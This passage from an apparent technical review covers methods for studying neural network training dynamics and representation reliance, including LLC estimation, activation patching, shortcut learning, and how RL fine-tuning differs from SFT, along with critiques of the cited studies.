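exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²),

where L is the average loss on n training examples, β sets how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and γ keeps them close to w\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the draws − loss at w\*).

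This works in the one-weight cases. For the loss w² with γ = 0, the draws follow a normal distribution and their average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. In real networks, the draws come from many small training steps with added noise.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide training into stages. They estimated it throughout training for a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched the stages.

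| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, using token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | to attend to the previous token in the heads that later serve the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | to continue repeated patterns with induction heads |
| from 17,000 | no major change found |

Runs with other seeds went through similar stages. A mechanism can start forming before the boundary of its stage. During the second stage, the heads of the later induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to the same directions of the residual stream, before their attention patterns visibly changed. The LLC fell during the third stage, so the model became simpler by this measure while it was learning something new. Hoogland and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this.

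The search for matching changes began only after the boundaries were known, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached. The estimates were stable anyway, but it is less clear what they measure before the network reaches a minimum.

A refined version of the LLC varies the weights of one component, such as a single attention head, while keeping all other weights fixed. It can also be measured on a particular kind of text. George Wang and colleagues used it to tell apart heads with different roles in small models whose mechanisms were already known.

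### Susceptibilities and larger models

More recent work also uses susceptibilities, which measure how a component's estimated response changes when the mix of training data shifts slightly. *Patterning* (2026) used the susceptibilities of a small language model to reweight its training examples, which made the model's induction circuit form earlier or later. This is stronger evidence than a match in timing because it shows that susceptibilities can identify data that affect when a mechanism forms.

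Researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. But in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) question what the LLC estimator measures at this scale. In Pythia 1B, the usual settings moved each weight by several times its normal size and changed the model's predictions, so the sampled weights were no longer meaningfully close to the trained solution.

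Ji and colleagues sampled only weights that preserve the predictions. Across all 154 checkpoints and all 144 attention heads and MLPs, they compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified by intervention. They also computed each component's curvature, meaning how steeply the predictions change when its weights move. When a component's curvature changed between neighbouring checkpoints, the damage from removing it tended to change in the same direction, with a median correlation of 0.51 after accounting for general training trends.

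Most of this agreement wasn't specific to the component, since pairing its curvature with the typical damage across all components gave almost the same value (0.50). An estimate of how many directions of a component's weights the predictions constrain was more specific, but it hardly followed the growth of components within the bracket circuit (0.09).

The distinction between w² and w⁴ also mattered very little near the trained weights, where effects beyond ordinary curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate. Unlike all the local measures, the less restricted draws tracked when the distance to the last open bracket became readable. They may still help find stages, even though one can't interpret them as the volume around the trained weights. These results come from one model and one artificial task, but they are a good reason not to use the LLC alone to date when a mechanism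 forms in a large model.

### Dividing a run with a hidden Markov model

A simpler method fits a hidden Markov model to ordinary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. The model represents a training run as a sequence of moves between a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics and probabilities of moving to the others. Fitting it to a series of checkpoints assigns each checkpoint to a state. Hu and colleagues proposed this for training runs in 2023, and ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* demonstrates it on modular addition. Without using the loss, the method found three phases that roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence.

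Grokking is a favourable test because weight decay shrinks the weights sharply during cleanup. A transition that leaves the weight statistics unchanged would be harder to find. A hidden Markov model assigns discrete states even to a run that changes smoothly, so the boundaries between states don't by themselves show that anything sudden happened.

The same demonstration recorded the loss on each of many examples at every checkpoint, then reduced these losses to their main directions of variation. The training run's path along these directions turned sharply when the network began to generalise. Olsson and colleagues had found a similar turn when induction heads formed.

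### Hidden transitions in single examples

Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, POLCA, groups examples that improve at the same time. It also separates the directions in which the weights move, because one example may depend on several skills learned at different times.

For an example x and a direction b in weight space, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

(slope of the loss on x along b) × (movement of the weights along b),

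plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move by −0.1 along each of two directions, and the slopes are 3 and −2. The loss changes by −0.3 and +0.2, and the total of −0.1 hides most of both changes. POLCA uses directions in which the average loss curves most strongly at various checkpoints. It adds up the changes along each direction over training and groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

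The researchers tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves distinguished the positions of the digits but not whether a digit required carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA. An older method that separates the loss by individual weights reached only 79%, although it also searches many directions and so, like POLCA, has more chances to find a good group.

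They also trained a language model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow a certain part of speech. Along one direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. These changes would have partly cancelled out in the average loss.

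The evidence that the changes are sudden is weaker. To date a "breakthrough", Kangaslahti and colleagues take the step t at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, where f is the loss along one direction. They call it hidden if, on average for the group, it comes after the overall loss has levelled off. By this measure, 36% of POLCA's groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But every curve has a step at which this expression is largest, even one that bends gently. For a loss that drops suddenly, it is also largest where the drop ends, not where it begins. A stricter test would compare the size of the bend with that in neighbouring periods or in repeated runs.

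POLCA is difficult to apply to existing large models because it needs closely spaced checkpoints. The arithmetic experiment measured the loss every 20 steps, whereas most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

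## Testing which representations the system relies on

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change either the input or the activations and see whether the answer changes. Knowing when the representation formed doesn't tell us whether the model uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that measuring a representation's strength can't replace such a test either.

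### Inputs on which two cues conflict

Suppose one network classifies objects by colour alone and another by shape alone. Among 100 test objects, both cues indicate the right class for 98, only colour does for one, and only shape does for one. Both networks score 99%, and they disagree on only two objects. If colour and shape always indicated the same class, no amount of ordinary data could distinguish the networks.

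A conflict input, in which colour and shape point to opposite answers, tests which cue the network relies on. Before training, the toy network adds its two hidden numbers, (2c, s), where c is colour and s is shape. Training changes the hidden numbers to (c, 2s) in case A and the readout weights to (1, 3) in case B. On the input c = +1, s = −1, the network's answer follows colour before training and shape afterwards in both cases. The test therefore detects the change but can't show whether it happened in the hidden numbers or the readout weights.

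### Ablation, swapping and steering

Ablation means removing a representation and measuring how much worse the system performs. The table shows the toy network's sums when one of its two hidden numbers is set to zero.

| | Input | Intact | Colour removed | Shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | c = +1, s = +1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Before training | c = +1, s = −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Case A | c = +1, s = +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
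| Case A | c = +1, s = −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Case B | c = +1, s = +1 | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Case B | c = +1, s = −1 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

On the conflict input, the answer flips only when the cue it follows is removed. When the cues agree, removing either one never flips the answer, because the other is enough. A researcher who ablated on ordinary inputs and counted correct answers would conclude that the network needs neither cue. The size of the sum is more informative. Before training, removing colour reduces it by 2 and removing shape reduces it by 1. After training, removing colour reduces it by 1 in case A and 2 in case B, and removing shape reduces it by 2 in case A and 3 in case B. Ablation therefore distinguishes the two cases. Colour has weakened in case A, whereas in case B it contributes as much as before and shape has overtaken it.

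A drop in performance after ablation is evidence that the representation is necessary for the behaviour on the inputs tested. The result also depends on the replacement value. In this example, each hidden number averages zero, but in a real model the average is rarely zero, and later layers may depend on it. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many inputs.

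Swapping activations between inputs, usually called activation patching, is more specific. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

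To swap only one direction v (of length one), one changes the receiving activation b by the difference from the source activation a along v:

b + (a · v − b · v)v.

In the toy network, we can take an object with c = s = +1 and give it the colour number of an object with c = −1. The sum becomes −2 + 1 = −1 before training, −1 + 2 = +1 in case A and −2 + 3 = +1 in case B. Only the untrained network's answer changes. The swap makes the cues conflict inside the network, which is useful when nobody can build an input with conflicting cues.

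Researchers can also locate the change by swapping whole layers between checkpoints. In case A, a network with the new hidden layer and the old readout follows shape, while one with the old hidden layer and the new readout follows colour. In case B, the results are reversed.

Steering supports the claim that the added direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network normally produces it this way. For example, the toy network follows colour before training, but subtracting 4 from the shape number of an object with c = s = +1 gives 2 + (1 − 4) = −1 and flips the answer. This makes the shape number −3, whereas on real inputs it is always +1 or −1.

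### Which cue a network comes to use

When several cues predict the label, the training data alone don't determine which one the network will use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on objects whose colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. After training, linear probes could decode colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode. Probes on untrained networks gave the same order (colour, shape, texture), so probing an untrained network is a low-compute way to predict which cue the network will favour after training.

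The researchers also tested reliance by training a smaller network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy cue was a linear function of the first half of each string, and the hard cue was a nonlinear function of the second half. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue did. They then measured how much the network used each cue on test data in which the other cue was uninformative. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time. It was trained on just 256 examples, so the balance between the cues might be different with more data.

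Probes could read the easy cue even when it was useless for the task, but they could read the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. Finding a hard feature with a probe may therefore be better evidence of use than finding an easy one.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They gave networks a "core" cue with higher predictivity and a "shortcut" cue with higher availability, then tested them on a grid of 900 points that included many conflicts. With answers ŷ of +1 or −1, a shortcut value z₁ and a core value z₂, their measure amounts to

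reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z₁)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z₂)|.

If colour is the shortcut, the toy network scores 1 before training and −1 in both trained cases. Some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal because the shortcut adds information. The researchers therefore subtracted the score of the statistically best classifier and called the remainder shortcut bias.

In one experiment, the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's scale in the input was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear networks were relatively unbiased. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that wide two-layer networks have this bias with ReLU but not without a nonlinearity. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, ResNet-18 also relied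 more on the larger object, even when that object was the less reliable cue. This may help explain results like those on Waterbirds, where the background fills most of the picture.

Availability and predictivity may be hard to separate outside such controlled data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased. When the data contained several shortcuts, the measure could also miss one that the network learned later than the others.

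### Different heads, same algorithm

Reliance can also move between components while behaviour stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked such changes in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the end of training, some attention heads detected the repeated name, others then passed on a signal not to attend to it, and finally "name-mover" heads copied the remaining name to the output.

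In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. On a task that involves counting upwards, the main head for producing the next item in a sequence lost this role late in training, just as a head in another layer took it over. Performance on both tasks remained stable.

To test whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers measured each of its steps at many checkpoints. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the responsible heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced the same target. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

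This is good evidence that the three steps persisted, but the researchers derived them from the finished model, and with a share of 50% to 70%, another mechanism could have grown or shrunk unnoticed. They also tested this kind of stability on only one simple task. In a representational profile, the reliance entry for a single head can fall to zero even though the model still relies on the same information.

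### Same answers, different strategy

The strategy can also change. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on sequences of eight labelled images followed by one to label. Each kind of image always had the same label, and the context always included labelled examples of the same kind as the final image. A model could therefore copy the label from the context or memorise it.

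The researchers used two tests to separate these strategies. In one, they replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence, so the model could succeed only by copying from the context. In the other, they left out the matching examples, so it had to rely on memory. Accuracy on the first test rose and later declined, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, so it did not reveal that the model was losing its ability to copy from the context. Earlier research with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before that ability peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million.

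A penalty on large weights preserved copying from the context until training ended. As in grokking, the penalty favoured the more general solution. Training on many classes of image, or on a few common classes and many rare ones, delayed the decline in copying. Natural language has both properties, but the researchers did not test large language models.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of a smaller model with two attention layers. They swapped the labels of the two images in the context so that they conflicted with the labels from training. On this test, a model that copies from the context scores 1, and a model that gives the label from training scores 0. During training, the score rose to a peak and then fell to 0. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and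 20 million training sequences.

The model's final strategy was to search the context for the label it had memorized. It scored 98.7% when the correct label appeared in the context next to the wrong image, but barely above chance when that label was missing.

The researchers then combined layers from different checkpoints. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training, behaviour hardly changed, except in early checkpoints from before that layer had formed. When they instead kept the first layer and input embedding from one checkpoint in all later ones, behaviour stopped changing from that point onwards. So the induction heads in the second layer stayed in place while changes in the first layer altered their input. These existing heads became part of a new algorithm, unlike in Pythia, where Tigges and colleagues had found new heads carrying out an existing algorithm.

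This model also shows why an ablation has to specify which path it removes. Cutting the first layer's direct connection to the output only reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 98.5%. Removing the first layer's contribution to the values that the second layer copies reduced accuracy to 59.3%, where chance was 50%.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads, which many researchers believed drive in-context learning in language models, with function-vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. An FV head carries a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt identified FV heads by giving a model examples with shuffled answers, replacing one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measuring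 how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads overlapped little, and in seven models not at all. But FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top induction heads can also remove some FV heads. The researchers repeated their mean ablation while sparing the top heads of the other type. In models above a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

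Induction heads mattered more than FV heads in most of the larger models when measured by the score Olsson and colleagues had used, which compares the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens. The two studies measured different abilities under the same name, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from FV to induction. Accuracy kept improving, so behaviour was less constant than in the previous examples.

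The researchers consider two explanations. Induction may help the model learn a better mechanism that then replaces it, although some FV heads never had high induction scores. Or the heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. Removing FV heads with low induction scores still harms performance, which counts against the second explanation. Removing induction heads during training would test the first more directly. Ablating heads at the intermediate checkpoints would also help show when the model starts to rely on them, since the FV score measures only whether a head can supply the task.

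### Components that compensate

Ablation can make an important component seem unnecessary. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found backup components in large language models that are normally inactive but respond when another component is missing. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and removing it causes a later head to raise its contribution from 0 to 2. The score falls by only 1, which understates what the first head normally does. Holding the later head at the activation recorded before the ablation would reveal the full effect of 3.

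The lower figure still correctly measures how much the whole model's performance drops when the head is lost, while the higher figure measures the head's contribution in normal operation. Researchers reporting on reliance should state which figure they are giving. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the same kind of compensation may keep performance stable when heads change roles during training.

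### Activations the network never produces

Interventions can also create activations that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this to be common across a wide range of methods, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. The way later layers react may then be poor evidence of how they normally work. Even a modest swap can have this problem. If colour and shape always agree in the training data, the toy network never produces the activation (2, −1) during training. Because an input with conflicting colour and shape would also produce this activation, the network's response to the swap shows which cue wins in a conflict, but not necessarily how the network handles ordinary inputs.

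*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a check for this. It records a component's normal activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the distance of a modified activation a from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)).

By default, it flags distances above 2. It then classifies a flagged intervention as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two outputs, and as "pernicious" otherwise.

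A fixed distance cutoff of 2 is questionable because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. If activations are normally distributed, about 5% exceed the cutoff in one dimension, but in 4,096 dimensions the typical distance is about 64, so nearly every unmodified activation would be flagged. A better cutoff would be based on the distances of held-out unmodified activations. Even then, a large effect outside the normal range is only a reason for suspicion, so *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) built test cases in which the harmful interventions are known and scored detectors against them. It also cites a finding that estimates from swapping activations include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the two activations, which is a good reason to choose pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible.

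### Directions that work through an unintended path

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can change the answer in the expected way through a path the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and the readout weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. The first number has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

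Suppose the input is x = 1, and we swap in the value from an input with x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source activations are (5, 0, 5) and the receiving activations are (1, 0, 1), so the result is (3, 2, 1). The third number is still 1, but the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced the signal. This happens because the two inputs differ in the first number, which the output ignores, and the swap uses that difference to raise the dormant second number from 0 to 2.

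They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They searched one MLP for the direction that, when swapped, most changed the model's preference between the two names. In the table, 0% means no change and 100% means the preference disappears on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
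| The best direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 127.5% |

If the MLP carried the information, swapping all of it should have had an effect at least roughly as large as swapping one direction. The residual-stream direction passed this check, and further experiments supported its role.

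Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They tested the third number in the small network, which is the intended path, by removing the ignored part. The output moved from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect, so the check would wrongly rule out that path. They also note that swapping the MLP direction changed which name GPT-2 chose in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components may contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

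The 20% figure depends on Wu and colleagues' choice to use the remaining part of the correct direction at its reduced length. When rescaled to length one, the remaining parts of both the correct and misleading directions produce the full change to 5. At reduced length, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one. The check therefore can't identify the right path in this small network with either scaling, because the output depends on only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the next weights respond to hundreds of directions.

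The objection is weaker against the comparison with the whole MLP. Wu and colleagues could reply that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think it unlikely in so many layers. Until someone finds evidence of such cancellation, a direction that works when the whole component doesn't is weak evidence of reliance. The problem is greater for methods that search with more flexible mappings. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a result that sufficiently flexible mappings can match any network to any algorithm.

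## What reward feedback changes, compared with imitation

Tests of whether a model relies on a representation are especially useful after reinforcement learning (RL), because RL may change how the model uses its representations more than it changes which ones it has.

### Copying an answer and scoring one

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the loss for imitation (SFT) and the loss for RL:

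SFT: −E[log π(y | x)], where the answer y comes from a fixed dataset,

RL: −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], where y comes from the model itself.

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and E is an average over prompts and answers. A is the advantage, which compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

Most of the studies below use an RL algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers each prompt several times. Suppose it answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Before rescaling, each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing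 from the problem.

SFT raises the probability of every token in the given answer, including wording the model would rarely have chosen, so the model may need new features to predict it. RL can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. RL should therefore change representations less than SFT does.

Reward feedback can change a model's outputs less than imitation does. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Dropping the wrong answer and keeping the proportions of the others gives 0.75 and 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, among distributions with only right answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model (0.92 nats here). They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a common class of RL methods ends at the closest solution of this kind. Imitating a teacher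 who always gives the rarer right answer leads to a divergence of 2.30 nats.

RL differs from SFT in that the model learns from its own answers and is penalised for wrong ones. To separate these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions in four ways. Training the model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, worked much like GRPO. With both methods, the model stayed closer to the original and forgot less than with the two methods that used other models' answers, one of which did penalise wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that SFT causes much less forgetting when the model generates new training answers at every epoch, but that generating them only once at the start is not enough. So part of the apparent effect of reward comes from the model learning from its own recent answers.

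The size of a change in a model's representations is a poor predictor of how much the model forgets. In a small image network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence between the old and new outputs explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while the shift in activations explained only about half.

### One fixed dictionary for a whole RL run

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues followed single features through RL with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO and used 13 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 600. At each one, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, then trained a single sparse autoencoder on the pooled activations. It has 12,288 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. The drift of latent f is

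Δ_f = (average strength of f at the last checkpoint) − (average strength of f in the base model).

The drift grew gradually over training, and about ten latents changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer examined. Judging by the tokens on which they were most active, the latents that grew responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the total growth happened in the first 50 steps.

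Du and colleagues conclude that RL makes a small, focused change near the output. The trend across layers supports their claim about where the change occurs, but its size is less certain. The dictionary left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed other changes. The set of active latents also changed by about 28%, which is not obviously small, and they did not train on neutral data to measure how much of this would have happened anyway. They report drifts of up to 0.81 for latents in the main dictionary in other runs, so the drift of 0.060 is meaningful only in comparison with the other layers. Activations this close to the output also largely reflect the next token, so a change in how the model begins its answers would appear there even if its mathematics stayed the same.

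Runs with other RL algorithms moved the latents in broadly similar directions (the average rank correlation between their drifts was 0.42), so the direction of change is not specific to GRPO.

### What the formatting features explain

The reward required a correct answer inside a particular tag or box. Du and colleagues therefore measured both strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the right format, and format-free accuracy, which ignores the format. In one example, the base model correctly answered 7 but left out the tag, so it failed the strict test.

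They then steered the base model by adding the directions of the latents that RL had strengthened, each multiplied by 10.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-free accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the effect of RL, but steering in random directions did not. RL mostly changed the format of answers. It made correctly formatted answers nearly six times as common, while accuracy regardless of format rose by only 0.033. All the scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, so this rise amounts to four more problems solved.

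Du and colleagues say that steering recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain, but they don't show how they calculated this figure. By the scores in their table, steering recovers 114% of the gain in strict accuracy (a gain of 0.142, compared with 0.125 for RL), 115% of the gain in format and about 175% of the small gain in format-free accuracy. Until they explain the 80%, it is better to cite the scores themselves.

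Arithmetic was harder to transfer. A separate set of latents was active during calculations, and removing them from the RL model reduced format-free accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.358 to 0.242. Removing a set of formatting latents or random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Yet forcing the arithmetic latents to be active in the base model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. These latents stayed active throughout the RL model's answers but faded in the base model's. They seem to be necessary for the calculation but not sufficient.

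Longer training may also have improved the model's mathematics. The researchers report that 2,000 further steps raised format-free accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408. However, the starting row's strict accuracy (0.050) and share of answers in the required format (10.8%) match the base model, not the checkpoint from which training continued. The rise therefore probably covers all of RL, not just the 2,000 added steps. If this test also had 120 problems, the model solved 13 more of them, which suggests an improvement but could be chance.

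Showing the base model a few worked examples gives a clearer idea of how much of RL's gain is format. On GSM8K, the examples raised accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, about 97% of the gain from RL, which reached 0.760 without examples. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, they raised it from 0.360 to 0.452, about 36% of the gain from RL, which reached 0.614.

### The same problems, taught in two ways

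Fixed-SAE Track had no imitation group. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, by Shi, Han and colleagues, compares both methods on the same 47,000 maths problems and the same base models. RL rewarded the models for correct final answers, while SFT trained them on full solutions written by a larger Qwen model, using only those with correct answers.

In the 7B model, both methods raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 40% to about 70%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 78% to 30% after SFT but only to 76% after RL. The researchers then trained crosscoders on the middle layer and scored each latent by the tuned model's share of its total decoder norm. A score of 0.5 again means that the latent's decoder vectors are equally long in both models, and a score of 1 means that the latent is found only in the tuned model. Most latents scored near 0.5 after either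 kind of training, but SFT produced many more near 1.

The crosscoders penalise decoder norms, and Minder and colleagues showed that this loss can make shared features look new. Suppose a feature's true decoder norm is 1 in the tuned model and 0.7 in the base model, which gives a true score of 1/(1 + 0.7) = 0.59. If the penalty shrinks each norm by 0.3, as in the earlier example, the measured score is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) = 0.64. If the base norm is only 0.3, the true score is 0.77, but the measured score is 1. The penalty can therefore make a feature that differs only moderately between two training methods look new in one of them.

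Both comparisons used the same loss, so the loss can't explain why SFT and RL differ. The finding that SFT changed the middle layer more than RL did still holds, and the researchers also observed it in a Llama model. Testing the claim that SFT created many new features requires latent scaling or probes on the base model.

Even the remaining difference may not come from reward. SFT used a learning rate 50 times that of RL and trained on text from another model. Half of the crosscoders' training text was also another model's reasoning, which resembles the SFT data more than the RL data. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites a finding that how well SFT generalises depends on optimisation choices, the data and the model's ability, so the learning rate and training data matter for behaviour too.

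There is weaker evidence that SFT's features form early and persist, while RL's keep changing. Shi and colleagues trained a new crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and compared the lists of the 50 latents most specific to the tuned model. During RL, these lists hardly overlapped until late in training. But the researchers don't explain how they matched latents across the separate crosscoders. RL also left few latents far from 0.5, so its top 50 may have differed only slightly from the latents below them, and noise could have reordered the list. The continued change in RL's features is therefore still a hypothesis.

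### Interventions on questions that only the RL model answered

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that explain why RL on mathematics helped with other subjects. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and selected latents that were more active in the RL model on all five non-mathematical tests. This gave 50 latents for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model.

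Setting these latents to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Setting the latents to a high value made the base models answer 13% to 56% correctly. These results don't depend on decoder norms, so the loss artefact is not the main concern here.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The RL model starts with all of them right and the base model with all of them wrong, so changing answers can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so switching from a wrong answer to another option at random would be right a third of the time. Amplifying the latents gave 36% accuracy for the 4B model and 13% for the 7B model. Without results for random latents, or for questions that both models answer correctly, these figures don't show that the latents carry a general ability. Du and colleagues' test of arithmetic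 latents is more convincing because it included such controls.

### How few weights RL changes

Several studies found that RL leaves most weights unchanged, which seemed to explain why it preserves so much of the base model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated two of the training runs and trained only these weights, they got almost the same models, which scored at least as well.

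The number of unchanged weights depends on numerical precision. Models usually run in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of RL, yet about 99% are unchanged after rounding. A change alters the stored value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight, or 0.000039 for a weight of 0.01. At a typical RL learning rate, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 13 steps in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same effect in a 30-billion-weight model under five RL set-ups.

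Two experiments confirm the role of rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated RL in a more precise number format, the model performed equally well, but almost all of its weights changed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

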